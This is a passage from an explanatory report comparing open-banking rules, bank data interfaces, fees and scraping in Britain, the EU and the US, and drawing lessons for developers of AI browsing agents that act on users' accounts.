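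Banking groups sued, and in July 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule. A federal court in Kentucky then barred the bureau from enforcing it during the rewrite, according to FindKnowDo's *Court Pauses CFPB's "Open Banking" Rule Pending Reconsideration*. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for a review that usually takes up to 90 days, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The bureau does not seem to have published the proposal by early December. Experts quoted by Berry (2026) in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the proposal allows banks to charge.

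Several large banks agreed to use tokens anyway. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that Truist agreed in March to give Plaid access through tokens instead of passwords, and that JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Citi had made similar agreements. Many companies use a format from the Financial Data Exchange, an industry group. BriefGlance's *Alkami's API Shift Signals a Safer, Smarter Future for Open Banking* (2026) reports that 130 million accounts are connected using this format, though it doesn't show how many of those accounts apps also access by scraping.

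PCBB reports that in June 2026 aggregators were still logging in with customers' passwords at smaller American institutions. Customer demand and security worries therefore seem to have been enough to move many large banks away from shared passwords, but not the whole industry. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* still lists a lack of standardisation among the obstacles in the United States.

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
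|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to offer an interface | An order to nine banks, and PSD2 | PSD2 | Customer demand and security, with the federal rule on hold |
| Common format | One national standard | None in PSD2 | A voluntary industry format |
| Who may connect | Authorised companies | Licensed companies | Companies that reach terms with a bank or use an aggregator |
| Consent | The customer approves access at her bank | The customer approves access at her bank | Depends on the agreement; the suspended rule requires yearly renewal |
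| Who pays for an unauthorised payment | The bank refunds her first and can recover the money from a provider at fault | The same | Existing consumer law and contracts between companies |

The American market shows that account access can become widespread without a legal duty. The CFPB notes that its estimates of account access are far higher, even per person, than the public figures from some other countries' systems. But much of that access came from scraping, so it is weak evidence that a voluntary market will produce narrow credentials.

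### Fees, gaps and continued scraping

An app that switches to a bank's interface depends on the bank to keep that interface running. Open Banking Limited publishes monthly performance figures for Britain. In June 2026, average availability across the banks, not weighted by size, was 99.35%, which means between four and five hours of downtime a month. That might not matter much to a budgeting app, but it could matter to someone paying at a checkout.

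Interfaces can also leave out data that customers see on the bank's own pages. The CFPB says some banks may withhold data to protect their market position, but it also criticises apps for collecting more than they need. A bank can therefore describe a restriction as privacy protection when it mainly hurts a competitor. The CFPB's 2024 rule lists the data that banks must share, which makes that argument harder to use.

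The fiercest American dispute is over fees. JPMorganChase began charging aggregators and says it has reached agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its interfaces. Banks argue that they pay to build and secure these systems. Fintech trade associations accuse the largest banks of trying to "crush competition". Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reports that both sides, in letters to the CFPB, used JPMorganChase's fees as evidence of what would happen if the bureau allowed such charges. Both arguments have some merit, since running an interface costs money, but a bank that sets the price of a competitor's access can set it too high.

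Offering an interface didn't always end scraping either. In autumn 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping and use interfaces run by Akoya, the banks' data-sharing vendor. Trustly stopped displaying Wells Fargo's logos, as the bank had demanded, but as of April 2026 it was still scraping the bank's customer data.

Akoya wants the CFPB to ban scraping. It argues that without a ban, banks will pay for interfaces while their customers remain exposed to the risks of scraping. The argument is strong where the interface is reliable, complete and affordable. Where it isn't, scraping is an app's only alternative, and a ban would give the bank more power over its competitors. A regulator that bans scraping therefore also needs rules on what the interface must provide and what it may cost.

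The slow transition has also helped the aggregators. The CFPB warns that the industry depends on a handful of them, and that they could charge too much or favour their own products. Aggregators are also attractive targets for thieves, as Drift was.

### What an agent's developer could borrow from banking

Banks had a reason to build narrower access because scrapers already had broad access through customers' shared passwords. Browsing agents put similar pressure on websites. Trustly's case suggests that offering a token won't be enough if broad access still works and is cheaper or more useful.

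Banks have a harder time closing the broad route to a browsing agent than they did to a scraper. An aggregator usually logs in from its own servers, so a bank can notice thousands of customers logging in from the same IP addresses, or ask for a code that the aggregator doesn't have. An agent in the user's browser works from her own device, after she has entered the code.

Small websites might get scoped tokens through their software suppliers, as small banks get their technology. Alkami supplies online banking software to many smaller institutions, so when it adopts the industry's interface, its customers don't each have to build one. A company that rents out shop software could likewise add scoped tokens for thousands of shops. The village sports club would get them only if its own software supplier added them too.

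A common format will be much harder to achieve across the web. Balances, transactions and payments look similar at every bank, so nine British banks could follow the same standard. But returning a parcel has little in common with renewing a prescription or changing a flight. Each industry would have to agree on its own format, such as one for changing flights or one for renewing prescriptions. An agent planning a weekend in Lisbon would need several of these formats and would still come across sites that used none of them.

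Licensing doesn't transfer easily either. Britain can keep a list of 145 providers because financial regulators already supervise the industry. No regulator does this for every site an agent might visit, and volunteers who maintain an open-source agent might struggle to get a licence. A licence also wouldn't stop an email from deceiving a licensed company's agent.

The law may not recognise an AI company as acting for the customer. The 2010 American law extends the right to financial data to "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB reopened the question of who counts as a representative. If it limits the term to people with a formal legal duty to the customer, such as trustees, many apps and AI companies could lose the right to ask for her data.

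The American rule also mainly concerns reading data, while many of an agent's tasks involve changing something. British open banking covers one kind of change, payments. An agent whose developer worked with an authorised provider could read the plumber's invoice and have the user's bank prepare the payment. She would see the payee and amount in her banking app and approve the payment there, so the agent wouldn't need her banking session.

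The bank could also catch a mistake she missed. Many British banks check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and the new EU rules extend a free check like this to all credit transfers, according to Clifford Chance. If a forged email combined the plumber's name with a fraudster's account number, the check should produce a warning. Finding the invoice would still require access to her mailbox, which open banking rules don't cover.
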